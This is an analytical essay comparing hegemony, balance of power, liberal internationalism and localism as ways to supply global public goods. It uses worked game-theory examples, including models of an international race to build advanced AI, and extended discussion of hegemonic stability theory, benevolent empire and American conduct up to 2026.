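# Hegemony, realism, liberal internationalism and localism: judging four visions of world order by how they coordinate global problems

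## What a world order has to do, and the four visions of it

World order is the settled arrangement of power, rules and expectations by which states deal with one another. It includes their relative military strength, the promises they have made in treaties, and the unwritten expectations each government has of its neighbours. No authority above states can enforce the agreements they make, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Anarchy in this narrow sense is compatible with long periods of peace and a great deal of trade.

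The four visions differ on how to order such a world. Hegemony puts one dominant power in charge of the main rules. Realism relies on a balance between rival powers, liberal internationalism on treaties and shared institutions, and localism on self-government by small communities.

A proposal for dealing with a global danger usually rests on one of these visions, even if its author doesn't say so. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can stand in for people at most intellectual work. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race would defeat its own purpose. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that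 far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* whether states would have selfish reasons to keep such a ban. The commission's proposal relies on one country taking the lead, while the institute's relies on a rule for every country. Either could be right about the danger but propose a remedy that fails, so judging them requires working out whether the states involved would do what is needed without a higher authority to make them.

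### Public goods and free riders

Much of what states want from a world order is a public good, meaning a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one user's enjoyment does not reduce. A stable climate is one example. *Why Cooperate?* (2009), a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book of the same name, explains the idea with the textbook case of a lighthouse. The light reaches every ship, including those whose owners paid nothing towards it, so a self-interested owner waits for someone else to build the lighthouse. Economists call an owner who enjoys the light without paying a free rider. If every owner tries to be one, nobody builds the lighthouse.

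A government can tax all the owners and build the lighthouse itself, but nobody has the power to tax countries. If thirty coastal states would all gain from a tsunami warning system, each can hope the other twenty-nine will pay for it.

How badly this turns out varies a good deal. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) start by observing that people free ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. One explanation they offer is that the theory assumed a single way of combining people's contributions, when there are several.

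### Four kinds of problem

The traditional theory treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, and under the best-shot rule, the largest does. If three states contribute 5, 3 and 1, they get 9 under the sum rule, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 5 under the best-shot rule. Barrett's 2007 book sorts global problems along similar lines and adds a class that Hirshleifer's rules do not cover, in which states have to refrain from doing something. Barrett's examples in the Carnegie Council talk *Why Cooperate?* (2007) include climate change, polio and asteroids.

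Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a problem of total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so the result depends on the sum of all states' cuts. A state that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone on earth, so the incentive to free ride is at its strongest. Other states can punish a country that breaks a trade deal by closing their markets to it, but they cannot exclude a country that fails to cut its emissions from the benefits of a cooler climate.

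Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, since the virus can spread again from any country where it survives. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is considerably smaller under this weakest-link rule. In the example of the three states above, if the state that gives 1 gives 2 instead, it doubles what every state receives, including itself, and no other state could have done this by giving more. He thought the same logic explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. It is still hard to deal with a country that cannot do its part because of war or poverty, or whose rulers do not care to. Somebody has to find the money and doctors for it and get its consent to let them in.

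Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful mission, and a second adds little. The theory expects the worst free riding here, and Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, in which the players moved one after another, strongly confirmed that expectation. Barrett, on the other hand, describes single best efforts as goods that one state or a small group can supply without the rest, which sounds like the opposite verdict. The two views fit together once one asks what the good is worth to its likeliest supplier. A state that stands to lose more from the impact than the mission costs would sooner fly the mission alone than see nobody fly it. Where several states are in that position, each has a reason to stall in the hope that another will go first. (Players in an experiment stake far less than governments do, so the results say more about the logic than about what a space power would do with a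 year's warning.)

Arms limits are an example of what Barrett calls mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do. As with polio, one country can spoil the result for all. But letting polio linger brings a country no benefit and leaves children sick, whereas arming in secret while others hold back gives it an advantage over them. A race for a transformative technology creates the same temptation on a larger scale, since such a technology could change the distribution of power or the conditions of life as much as industrialisation or nuclear weapons did.

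Barrett's remaining class is coordination on standards, such as international time. A world order has to do little here, because once most countries keep time by one system, a country that uses another mainly inconveniences itself.

An order can therefore cope with one problem and fail at another, so its record on one kind of danger is weak evidence of how it would handle a different kind. A dominant power with a large space programme could deal with an asteroid alone, but it could not vaccinate children in a district whose government turns away foreign doctors. A network of village clinics might reach those children, but it could not stop an asteroid.

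### A race between two states

A simple game illustrates mutual restraint. Two states are developing the same powerful technology. Each chooses between care, which is slow, and haste, which skimps on safety, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers measure how much each state values each outcome, with State 1's first.

| | State 2 takes care | State 2 makes haste |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
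| State 1 makes haste | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. If State 2 takes care, State 1 gets a payoff of 4 from haste and 3 from taking care. If State 2 makes haste, State 1 gets 1 from haste and 0 from taking care. Haste is better in either case, so game theorists say that it dominates. State 2 reasons the same way, so both states choose haste and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by taking care.

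More trust would not help them. Let *q* be State 1's estimate of the probability that its rival will take care. Care is then worth 3*q* to State 1, and haste is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 1, so haste is worth one point more however much State 1 trusts its rival. Barrett (1999) concluded that under anarchy, where each state decides for itself, a single round of this game is fatal to the collective good, though repeated play can soften the result.

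Now suppose a hasty programme could cause a disaster that harms both the state running it and its rival. That risk lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, and everything else stays the same.

| | State 2 takes care | State 2 makes haste |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| State 1 makes haste | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

State 1 now does better to answer care with care (3 against 2), but it still does better to answer haste with haste (1 against 0). Mutual care and mutual haste are both stable, because neither state gains by switching alone. Which one occurs depends on what each state expects of the other. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, a coordination game or a stag hunt. If *q* is the probability that the rival chooses care, State 1 can expect a payoff of 3*q* from care and 1 + *q* from haste, so it should choose care whenever it thinks its rival is more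 likely than not to do the same.

Researchers disagree about whether the race for advanced AI resembles the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the RAND research institute, derive both games from one model. The state that develops the technology first receives *A*, the other receives a smaller *B*, and if either has rushed, both bear a shared cost *c*. A careful state whose rival rushes has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and an assurance game when it is smaller. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter, the threshold is a shared cost of 2. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, similarly finds that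 adding cumulative shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, states the dividing line as a probability of disaster. If disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, a 10 per cent chance of it is enough to make the race an assurance game; if 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. The post correctly notes that this threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race to the other side, but a worse loss does raise the trust a state needs in its rival before it chooses care. If the careful loser's payoff in the assurance game falls from 0 to −1, State 1 must think the chance that its rival will be careful is better than two in three. Katzke and Futerman stress that, conversely, the more ruinous a mutual race would be, the less certainty each state needs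 about the other, so inspections could be far from perfect and still suffice. In the same game, with the careful loser's payoff back at 0, cutting the payoff of mutual haste from 1 to one half lowers the required chance to one in three.

Much therefore depends on whether a government fears the race itself more than being left behind. Katzke and Futerman give an example that goes against their own hopes. Suppose a US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will build. They answer that a credible agreement would reduce the 20 per cent, which is true but assumes trust that the two states lack.

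Roussel and colleagues let the two states differ in strength. They assign a racing state a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, and ask how bad the catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe victory, before pausing serves a state's own interest. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that an unavoidable race becomes a game of trust when the harm is about 1.6 times the value of victory. Above roughly 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. Abraham and colleagues' model has no equivalent of this second threshold, because a careful state in it suffers the shared harm anyway once its rival has rushed. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a careful state that wins against the odds averts the catastrophe. If one state has a large lead, it may pause out of caution while the laggard races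 to overtake it.

These thresholds deserve some suspicion. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, two of its seven authors work at the institute that called for the ban, and nobody has measured the cost of losing control. The paper also acknowledges that it treats this cost as an objective fact, when two governments may well hold different beliefs about it. Still, in all the models, whether states must race depends on the payoffs, so anyone who says that they must, or that they need not, ought to state which payoffs they are assuming.

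### The four visions

Hegemony is the position of one state strong enough to set and uphold the main rules for other states, which remain formally independent. The case for it starts from the idea that a state that gains enough from safe sea lanes or stable money will pay for them itself, even if others free ride. This idea underlies hegemonic stability theory, which scholars associate with the economist Charles Kindleberger. Some advocates go further and defend benevolent imperialism, the view that a dominant power should use its strength, including force where needed, for the good of those it leads or rules. The historian Niall Ferguson defended a liberal American empire in *Colossus* (2004). The standard objection is that power corrupts, and no one could hold the dominant state to its good intentions.

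Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any government above states, and don't expect states to be benevolent. Hans Morgenthau, Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer disagree about whether states want security or power above all, but all three hold that order depends on how power is distributed among states. A balance of power gives rivals reason to be careful because they can hurt each other, and it works even between governments that detest each other. One danger is the security dilemma, in which one state's defences alarm its neighbours. Critics object that a balance settles disputes by strength, so the losers resent the settlement and wait for a chance to overturn it.

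Liberal internationalists believe that states can secure lasting cooperation through law, treaties, trade and shared institutions. Immanuel Kant sketched a league of free states in 1795, and Woodrow Wilson tried to found one. Robert Keohane and John Ikenberry are the best-known recent theorists. In this view, institutions let states see what the others are doing and make bargaining easier. Ikenberry adds that when a strong state accepts limits on itself, weaker states consent even to rules that favour the strong. Critics usually object that states opt out when a rule starts to harm their interests, and that powerful states apply the rules more strictly to others than to themselves.

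Localists see size as the problem. Leopold Kohr argued in *The Breakdown of Nations* (1957) that great powers do great harm because of their size, and E. F. Schumacher's *Small Is Beautiful* (1973) made a similar case about economies. Localists want small self-governing communities to hold most of the power and live within local ecological limits. They argue that people who drink from a river have a reason to keep it clean and can see who is polluting it, and that a community of fifty thousand cannot start a world war. Sceptics reply that the system then depends entirely on good local leaders, and that no higher authority can remove a bad one.

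The four visions are ideal types, pure forms that real policies mix. Mazarr, Priebe and colleagues (2017) use the same term for a different set of four in *Alternative Options for U.S. Policy Toward the International Order*, which they wrote at RAND for an office of the US Department of Defense. They ask who makes the rules and whether the rules bind the states that make them.

| | Washington and its allies make the rules | The great powers make the rules together |
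|---|---|---|
| Rules leave their makers free | Coalition Against Revisionism | Great-Power Concert 2.0 |
| Rules bind everyone | Democratic Order | Global Constitutional Order |

The Coalition Against Revisionism, an American-led group opposing states that want to overturn the present rules, combines hegemony and realism. The Democratic Order is liberal internationalism within a club of democracies led by the United States. The Great-Power Concert is a realist order whose members meet and compromise, and the Global Constitutional Order comes closest to the liberal ideal. Localism has no counterpart among the four, because Mazarr and colleagues leave out orders that work through regions or non-state networks. They also assume that the United States keeps a leading role in all four orders, which suits a study of American policy but makes it less useful to anyone else.

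Their question about binding rules is more revealing for judging proposals. They observe that the United States has expected most states to follow the rules most of the time, while reserving a right to break them when it thought fundamental interests were at stake. The same powerful states have submitted to formal World Trade Organization rulings on trade but bypassed the UN Security Council on matters of war. In the Coalition Against Revisionism, members would cooperate on common problems where their interests align and no key security issue is at stake. That might be enough for polio, but a race for a decisive weapon is almost by definition a key security issue, so this cooperation would not cover it.

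Labels can also hide disagreements. *Disentangling Grand Strategy* (2018) sorts American strategies partly by whether they treat domestic institutions as critical to US interests, and notes that scholars who agree on a strong military presence abroad may disagree about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Someone who knows only that a proposal is "realist" or "liberal" knows little about what it would require when a state cheats.

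### Five questions for any proposal

It is more useful to ask how each proposal would get states to act, whichever vision it comes from. Five questions cover most of what we need to know.

- Who pays? Total effort needs many payers and a single best effort only one willing payer. With a weakest link, richer states usually have to pay for a country that cannot.
- Who verifies? In an assurance game this matters most, since each state will take care only if it believes that the other is doing so. Inspection carries a danger of its own. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who trace the rarity of arms control to the need for monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance and not so much that it threatens the security of the state under inspection.
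- Who enforces? In a prisoner's dilemma good information is not enough, and somebody has to change the payoffs. In the game above, a penalty of more than one point on the lone racer would make mutual care stable, if some state or body were able and willing to impose it.
- Who is bound? A rule may cover every state, or only those too weak to refuse it. Applying it to some states and not to others in a like case is a double standard, and it gives the states under the rule a reason to stop obeying.
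- Who can leave? An opt-out is a state's choice to stay outside an agreement, exempt itself from part of it or quit. A climate agreement can survive the absence of a small emitter, while one absent country can undo the eradication of a disease, and one absent great power can restart an arms race.

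## Relying on a benevolent dominant power

Hegemonic stability theory holds that the world economy is stable when one state dominates it and unstable when none does. It builds on the idea that a large enough beneficiary will pay for a public good alone. Charles Kindleberger, who had worked on the Marshall Plan of aid to Europe, set out the reasoning in *The World in Depression* (1973). The political scientist Robert Keohane, who did not accept the theory, named it in 1980.

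### Kindleberger's account of the 1930s

The banking crisis of 1931 was central to Kindleberger's explanation of why the slump that began in 1929 went so deep and lasted so long. Eichengreen and DeLong retrace the crisis in their *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*. The crisis began in Vienna, a minor financial centre, and spread to Berlin because German banks held deposits there. It then reached London, where merchant banks had lent to German banks and firms, and later New York. Investors who could not tell which other banks were in difficulty began to fear for all of them.

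In Kindleberger's view, a strong enough country could have steadied the system by doing three things.

- It could have kept its market open to goods that other countries were desperate to sell, so that they could go on earning money abroad.
- It could have made long-term loans abroad during the slump, when private lenders were pulling back.
- It could have lent freely for short periods in the panic itself, as a central bank does for banks at home.

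All of this costs the leader money, since its own producers face more competition and some of the loans go bad. Britain had done the job before 1914 but could no longer afford it, and the United States, which could, did not yet see it as its responsibility. Each country then protected itself, which left them all worse off.

Kindleberger, the founder of the theory, became famous for concluding that the world economy needs "one stabilizer", but he regarded a dominant power as second best. Near the end of the book he listed three good futures: renewed American leadership, European leadership, and international institutions to which states would hand over some economic sovereignty. He called the institutions the most attractive of the three and perhaps the least likely.

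### A leader that coerces

Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner, two political scientists in the realist tradition, kept Kindleberger's link between dominance and stability but gave the dominant power a different motive. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, a history of the debate, quotes Gilpin's recollection that Kindleberger saw the United States as pursuing cosmopolitan goals, while Gilpin and Krasner saw it as pursuing the national interest. Such a leader may force foreign markets open for its own security, or threaten to cut off trade or investment until other states help pay for a public good.

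Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), as summarised in Ikenberry's *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*, built this into a theory of how orders rise and fall. A powerful state comes out of a great war and writes rules that serve its interests. Technology and industry then spread to other countries, so the distribution of power shifts while the rules stay the same. The rising states press for rules that suit them better as long as they expect the gains to justify the effort. At history's great turning points, a war between the leader and its challengers has decided who writes the next rules. Stability under a dominant power is therefore temporary in Gilpin's account, and the prospect of it ending in war is alarming in a world with nuclear weapons.

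The difference between the two versions matters for a race between great powers. Kindleberger's leader supplies things that money can buy, such as loans, vaccines or a mission to deflect an asteroid, but it cannot make other states show restraint just by spending more itself. Penalising a state that races alone requires a coercive leader like Gilpin's. Such a leader might well deter a smaller rival from racing, but nobody could punish the leader if it raced.

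A state strong enough to lead others can also exploit them. A country that buys a large share of the world's exports can tax its imports and push their price down, because the sellers have few other customers. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, cites two estimates of what Britain lost in the nineteenth century by trading freely instead. Donald McCloskey put the loss at 4 per cent of national income at most. Douglas Irwin put it at about half a per cent in the very short run, and found that Britain gained once he counted the tariff cuts that its example encouraged abroad. If Irwin is right, Britain's generosity in trade needs no special explanation, because Britain profited from it. The British case would then not show how a leader behaves when generosity is expensive.

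### The arithmetic of leadership

Suppose a public good costs 10 and yields benefits worth 30 to the world as a whole. A state that receives half of the benefit gains 15, so it can pay the entire cost and still come out 5 ahead. The other states share the remaining 15 and pay nothing. Now suppose the leading state declines until it receives only 30 per cent of the benefit. It gains 9, which is less than 10, so it stops paying. The good is still worth three times what it costs, but no state gains enough to pay for it alone.

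A state will pay for the good alone when its share of the benefit exceeds the cost divided by the total benefit, which is one third in this example. If the good cost 1 instead of 10, any state with more than a thirtieth of the benefit would buy it, and the world would not need a dominant power. If it cost 25, even a state with half the benefit would refuse, so a dominant power makes a difference only for goods whose cost is in between.

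Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, replied that a small group can take the leader's place. In the example, two states with 30 per cent each gain 18 together. If they split the cost of 10, each pays 5 for a benefit of 9, a net gain of 4. Neither can free-ride, because the other would not pay the full 10 for a benefit of 9. A state that refuses to pay its half therefore gets nothing. Snidal concluded that hegemony is only a special case of international cooperation.

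He went further and used simple models to show that a leader's decline can improve matters. Suppose a second unit of the same good also costs 10 but yields only 18. A leader with half the benefit would gain 9 from it and would not buy it. Two states with 30 per cent each would jointly gain 10.8, so together they would buy both units. The world would get more of the good, and more than one country would pay for it. This assumes that the others had left everything to the leader while it was strong. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, found Snidal's defence of his conclusion ill-founded but reached much the same conclusion with a different model.

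A small group faces problems that a single leader does not. Each of the two states would contribute up to 9 rather than go without the first unit, so a split of 1 and 9 is as possible as one of 5 and 5, and both may hold out for better terms until it is too late. A third state with 30 per cent makes agreement harder, because any two of the three can now provide the good and each would prefer to be the one that stays out. Gowa thinks critics of the theory overstated their case partly because they gave too little weight to such obstacles, since states react to one another's moves and hide what they know. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposes that a few great powers can act as a "group hegemon", but that they need an institution to hold them to their promises.

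Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, modelled how a leader's size affects what it asks of its partners when states interact repeatedly. A very large leader builds institutions with a few partners who contribute a lot, while a smaller leader gathers many partners who contribute little. Participation generally rises as the leader weakens. Climate policy needs many partners who each contribute more than a little. For a race among two or three capable states, a few deep commitments would be worth more than many shallow ones, provided that the rival is among the partners.

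The historical evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. Cohen reports that Krasner's own study of trade from 1820 to the 1970s fitted the theory in only half of its six periods. Barry Eichengreen compared the gold standard, the years between the wars and the post-war system of fixed exchange rates, and found evidence on both sides. Two periods with a leader and one without are too few to settle the question. Stone and colleagues consider the theory "rather thoroughly discredited", though they agree that the distribution of power affects how states cooperate. Only a narrower claim survives, that a state which benefits greatly from a shared good will sometimes provide it when no other state does.

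### The case for benevolent empire

Some American and British writers go further and argue that a dominant power should preserve its dominance and use it for the general good. Krauthammer (1990) wrote *The Unipolar Moment* while American troops were gathering in the Persian Gulf after Iraq invaded Kuwait. He argued that the world had only one power able to decide a conflict wherever it chose to, and he expected this to last for decades. He thought the international coalition against Iraq was mostly for show. Without American pressure, he argued, there would have been no embargo and no threat of force, and other countries would have abandoned Kuwait as the League of Nations had abandoned Abyssinia.

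Krauthammer also denied that stability is natural. He argued that the nineteenth century was calm for Americans because the British navy patrolled the oceans, a protection that no longer existed. He expected new dangers to come from small, aggressive states with weapons of mass destruction, and named Iraq as the prototype. The United States was spending 5.4 per cent of its national product on defence, roughly half the share it had spent under President Kennedy. Krauthammer thought this was a modest price for a trading nation that needed safe seas and solvent customers.

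William Kristol and Robert Kagan gave the policy its slogan, "benevolent global hegemony", in an essay hosted by the Carnegie Endowment (1996). In another essay there, Carnegie Endowment (1998), Kagan argued that American dominance is good for a vast portion of the world's population and that foreign leaders who call for several centres of power do not seriously want them. He has a point that people often compare American power with an ideal world when they should compare it with the orders that might replace it. In 1998, for example, a Pole or a South Korean could easily have named a nearby country whose dominance would be worse. The Cato Institute's *The World America Made*, a critical review of one of his later books, reports his view that other countries tolerate American power because it is far away.

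Kristol and Kagan wanted other countries to remain formally independent. Robert Cooper, a British diplomat who had advised Tony Blair, went further in his 2002 essay on "the new liberal imperialism". He thought that failed states export crime, disease and terrorism, and that their neighbours cannot simply wait for them to recover. He openly accepted a double standard, in which European countries could rely on law with each other but would have to use force and even deception with more old-fashioned states. The imperialism he proposed would bring order and would depend as far as possible on consent, as when countries in the Balkans accepted foreign administrators and soldiers.

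Ferguson made the economic and historical case for liberal empire in *Colossus*. He argued that some countries had fared worse under their own rulers than they might have under a liberal empire that provided honest courts, sound money and open trade. His advocacy is odd because he doubted that the United States, the only candidate, would provide them. He thought Americans would not admit that they had an empire and lacked the money, settlers and patience to run one.

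The case for benevolent empire is strongest in emergencies. If a government is massacring its people and the Security Council cannot agree, a state that can fly in troops may be the only one able to stop the killing. The case is much weaker after the emergency, when the foreign power starts to govern.

### Ruling people without their consent

Abraham Lincoln stated the moral objection in an 1854 speech against slavery, when he said that no man is good enough to govern another without the other's consent. The objection applies even to a ruler who behaves well. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes the same point about freedom in general, arguing that someone with a kind master is still at that master's mercy because the master can stop being kind at any time.

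John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company, thought despotism legitimate over peoples he considered barbarous, as long as it aimed to improve them. The UN General Assembly rejected this reasoning in 1960, when it declared that a lack of political or economic preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. A practical argument against it comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that famines do not occur in functioning democracies, because a government that must face voters has a reason to prevent them. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under a British government that no Bengali could vote out.

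A power that removes a tyrant does not gain his subjects' consent by doing so. Defenders of intervention answer that the subjects have not consented to the tyrant either, which is true and may justify removing him.

The objection has less force against a leader whose followers can leave. *Robert Kagan's Selective Memory*, a hostile reply from the Quincy Institute, says that Kagan describes hegemony as willing submission without domination or exploitation. One test of that description is what happens when a follower leaves. France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, and American troops left the country. After Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, Soviet tanks crushed its government within days. But the United States was less restrained closer to home, where the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954. American leadership in this period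 had real consent in Western Europe but little in Central America.

### Does power corrupt?

Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt is partly a claim about psychology, and psychologists have tried to test it. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked 57 students to recall either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. A third of those who had recalled having power drew the letter so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. But a large replication project, *Many Labs 3* (2016), repeated the test with students at some twenty universities and did not find the effect.

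An experiment by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) provides more direct evidence. It put 478 people into groups in which a leader decided how much money everyone received. Leaders could choose options that raised their own earnings but reduced the group's total. Those who were assigned more followers or a wider range of options made more of these selfish choices. In a second study with 240 people, leaders who had tested as honest behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

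This is decent evidence that unaccountable power makes people more selfish in a laboratory, but weak evidence about governments, which consist of many people who check each other's work and replace each other. A president may behave better than a student with three followers when advised by a conscientious cabinet, or worse when surrounded by flatterers.

The structural form of the objection is stronger because it holds even if power does not change the ruler. A well-meaning ruler still makes mistakes, and they continue if the people who suffer from them can neither remove the ruler nor force a correction.

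The obvious case is the Iraq war of 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded to remove Saddam Hussein and the weapons of mass destruction they said he had. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq the previous November, and in March they reported no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. France, Germany and Russia opposed an invasion, and the Security Council did not authorise one. After the invasion, an American-led search found no stockpiles. In *The Curious Case of American Hegemony*, Hendrickson considers the explicit imperial ambition of those years as surprising as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

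An American administrator, Paul Bremer, then governed Iraq for more than a year. In May 2003 he barred senior members of the ruling Baath party from public jobs and disbanded the army, which left hundreds of thousands of trained soldiers without work. Many observers blame these orders for feeding the insurgency that followed. Iraqis could not vote Bremer out, and the United States could veto any Security Council penalty against it. American voters could have removed the president in November 2004 but re-elected him, and his strategy changed substantially only after his party lost Congress in 2006. By the end of 2011 the group Iraq Body Count had recorded more than 100,000 civilian deaths from violence.

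Supporters of the war point out that Saddam had killed a great many Iraqis himself, and that the country held competitive elections in 2005. They can add that the leader left. But that correction came after Iraqis had regained their own government, which negotiated a departure date in 2008 and later refused to exempt American soldiers from Iraqi courts. The inspections are the most worrying part of the story for anyone who hopes a dominant power will police a dangerous technology. A state will hesitate to open its laboratories if it thinks the leader may attack no matter what the inspectors find.

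### Can a leader bind itself?

In *After Victory* (2001), Ikenberry argued that a state that has just won a great war has reason to restrain itself, because it knows its advantage will fade. If it exploits its position, weaker states will resist, and enforcement will be expensive. It does better to give up some freedom of action through institutions that also bind its followers. Weaker states accept the leader's rules because the institutions give them a say and make it harder for the leader to dominate or abandon them. The leader gets an order that may outlast its supremacy. Ikenberry's main example is the settlement after 1945, which included NATO and the institutions that managed trade and money.

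In the Ikenberry volume, David Lake adds that liberal democracies have led more successfully than other states because their constitutions limit abuses of power at home. If so, foreigners can rely on constitutional limits that they did not have to create themselves.

American conduct since January 2025 has made this argument much harder to defend. In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on nearly all American trading partners, including close allies. Foreign governments could not get a binding final ruling on the tariffs from the World Trade Organization, because the United States had blocked appointments to the organization's appeals body until that body stopped working in 2019. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without authorisation from the Security Council. In the same month Trump threatened European allies with tariffs for opposing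 his attempt to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory, though he dropped the threat within days. He also withdrew the United States from many treaties and international bodies.

The most effective restraint was domestic. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them. This supports Lake only partly, because Trump soon imposed new tariffs under a different law.

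Ikenberry explained why a far-sighted dominant power should want to limit its own freedom of action. His argument is much less helpful once that power stops wanting to, because the benefits of restraint arrive over decades and a president serves four years at a time. Institutions still make withdrawal harder, and NATO has so far survived. But a state that accepts inspections or gives up a weapon because the dominant power has promised restraint is relying on every future government of that power as well as the present one.

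### Do other states push back?

If weaker states could combine against a leader that misbehaves, they would provide some of the correction that institutions do not. Realists have long expected states to do this, and by the early 2000s they had to explain why no military alliance had formed against the United States. Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued in 2005 that states were resisting by milder means, which they called soft balancing. Pape defined it as the use of non-military tools to delay, frustrate and undermine aggressive American policies. In March 2003, for example, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, while France and Germany worked against the war at the United Nations. Pape thought such cooperation could build trust among the resisting states and later lead to a military coalition.

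Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied in the same issue of the journal *International Security* that soft balancing was ordinary diplomacy under a new name. Governments oppose American policies for many reasons unrelated to checking American power. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, faced an election in 2002 in which opposing the Iraq war won votes. Russia sold arms to China because its weapons factories needed customers. To show that these governments were soft balancing, one would have to show that they acted as they did because the United States was too strong, and would otherwise have acted differently.

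Brooks and Wohlforth had the stronger argument about the 2003 Iraq war. The coalition that opposed the war at the United Nations neither stopped it nor became an alliance. Their test is demanding, though, and a government with mixed motives can still obstruct a dominant power. Turkey's parliament refused to let US troops invade from Turkish territory, which changed the invasion plan regardless of the deputies' motives.

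In *The Present Danger*, by contrast, Kagan and Kristol argue that foreigners object to American power itself, so a more modest foreign policy would not end the resentment. The last two years suggest that opposition also depends on whether Washington courts its allies or threatens them. In January 2026 the European Union concluded a trade agreement with India after talks that had begun in 2007, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle-sized powers to act together. India and the EU had good commercial reasons for a deal anyway, as Brooks and Wohlforth would point out, but American tariffs made those reasons more pressing.

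None of this would restrain a leader quickly. New trade routes and arms industries take years to build, and a race for a decisive technology, such as advanced AI, might be over sooner. Pushback also works least well where it is most needed, against a leader so far ahead that its rivals have no hope of catching up.

### Signs that a leader is ceasing to be benevolent

A dominant power's official language is a poor guide to its benevolence, since almost every empire has claimed to serve its subjects. Maynes (1998), in *Perils of and for Imperial America*, doubted that the hegemony Kristol and Kagan proposed would be benevolent, because they meant to achieve it through a massive increase in defence spending. Such spending is not conclusive evidence, since a power that protects others also needs weapons, but Maynes was right to consider how the hegemony would be achieved.

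A demand that others pay more is also ambiguous. In the arithmetic above, a leader whose share of the benefit falls from 50 to 30 per cent needs a partner, even if its intentions are kind. If it asks a partner with the same share to pay 5 of the 10, it is sharing the burden. If it demands 9, it is taking everything the partner would gain. If it demands more than 9, the partner would be better off without the good and would pay only under threat. Demands for territory or trade concessions unrelated to the cost of the good belong in the same category.

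Kindleberger's three tasks are another test of a leader, because its priorities are clearest in a crisis. It may close its market just when others need to sell, or lend only to its friends. In October 2025 the US Treasury gave Argentina a 20-billion-dollar credit line during a run on its currency, as Kindleberger wanted a leader to do. But Trump said that American generosity would depend on the party of his ally, President Javier Milei, doing well in that month's elections. A lender of last resort that makes its help depend on who wins a borrower's election has begun to use a public good for its own ends.

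Followers should also notice when the leader exempts itself from a rule it still enforces on others, and when it starts to punish states for leaving. The most serious warning signs are likely to appear inside the leading state. Only its own courts, voters and auditors have a regular power to correct it, so a government that weakens them also removes the protection foreigners depend on. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse in federal departments. Few foreign governments treated the dismissals as a foreign policy issue, although they had more reason to worry about them than about many of the speeches they protested against.

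## Relying on a balance of power between rivals

Realists expect restraint on a dominant state to come from other states strong enough to hurt it, and would not trust its own courts and voters to restrain it. Suppose three states have strengths of 5, 4 and 3. The strongest could defeat either of the others separately, but those two have a combined strength of 7. The weaker two have reason to help each other, even if their governments are hostile, because if one fell, the other would face the strongest alone. A state can also balance by building up its own forces, which takes longer but doesn't depend on an ally.

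Holding the strongest state in check is a public good for the others, so each is tempted to free ride. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would take on the burden of stopping Germany. Political scientists call this buck-passing, and it can cause a balance to form too late.

### What realists advise

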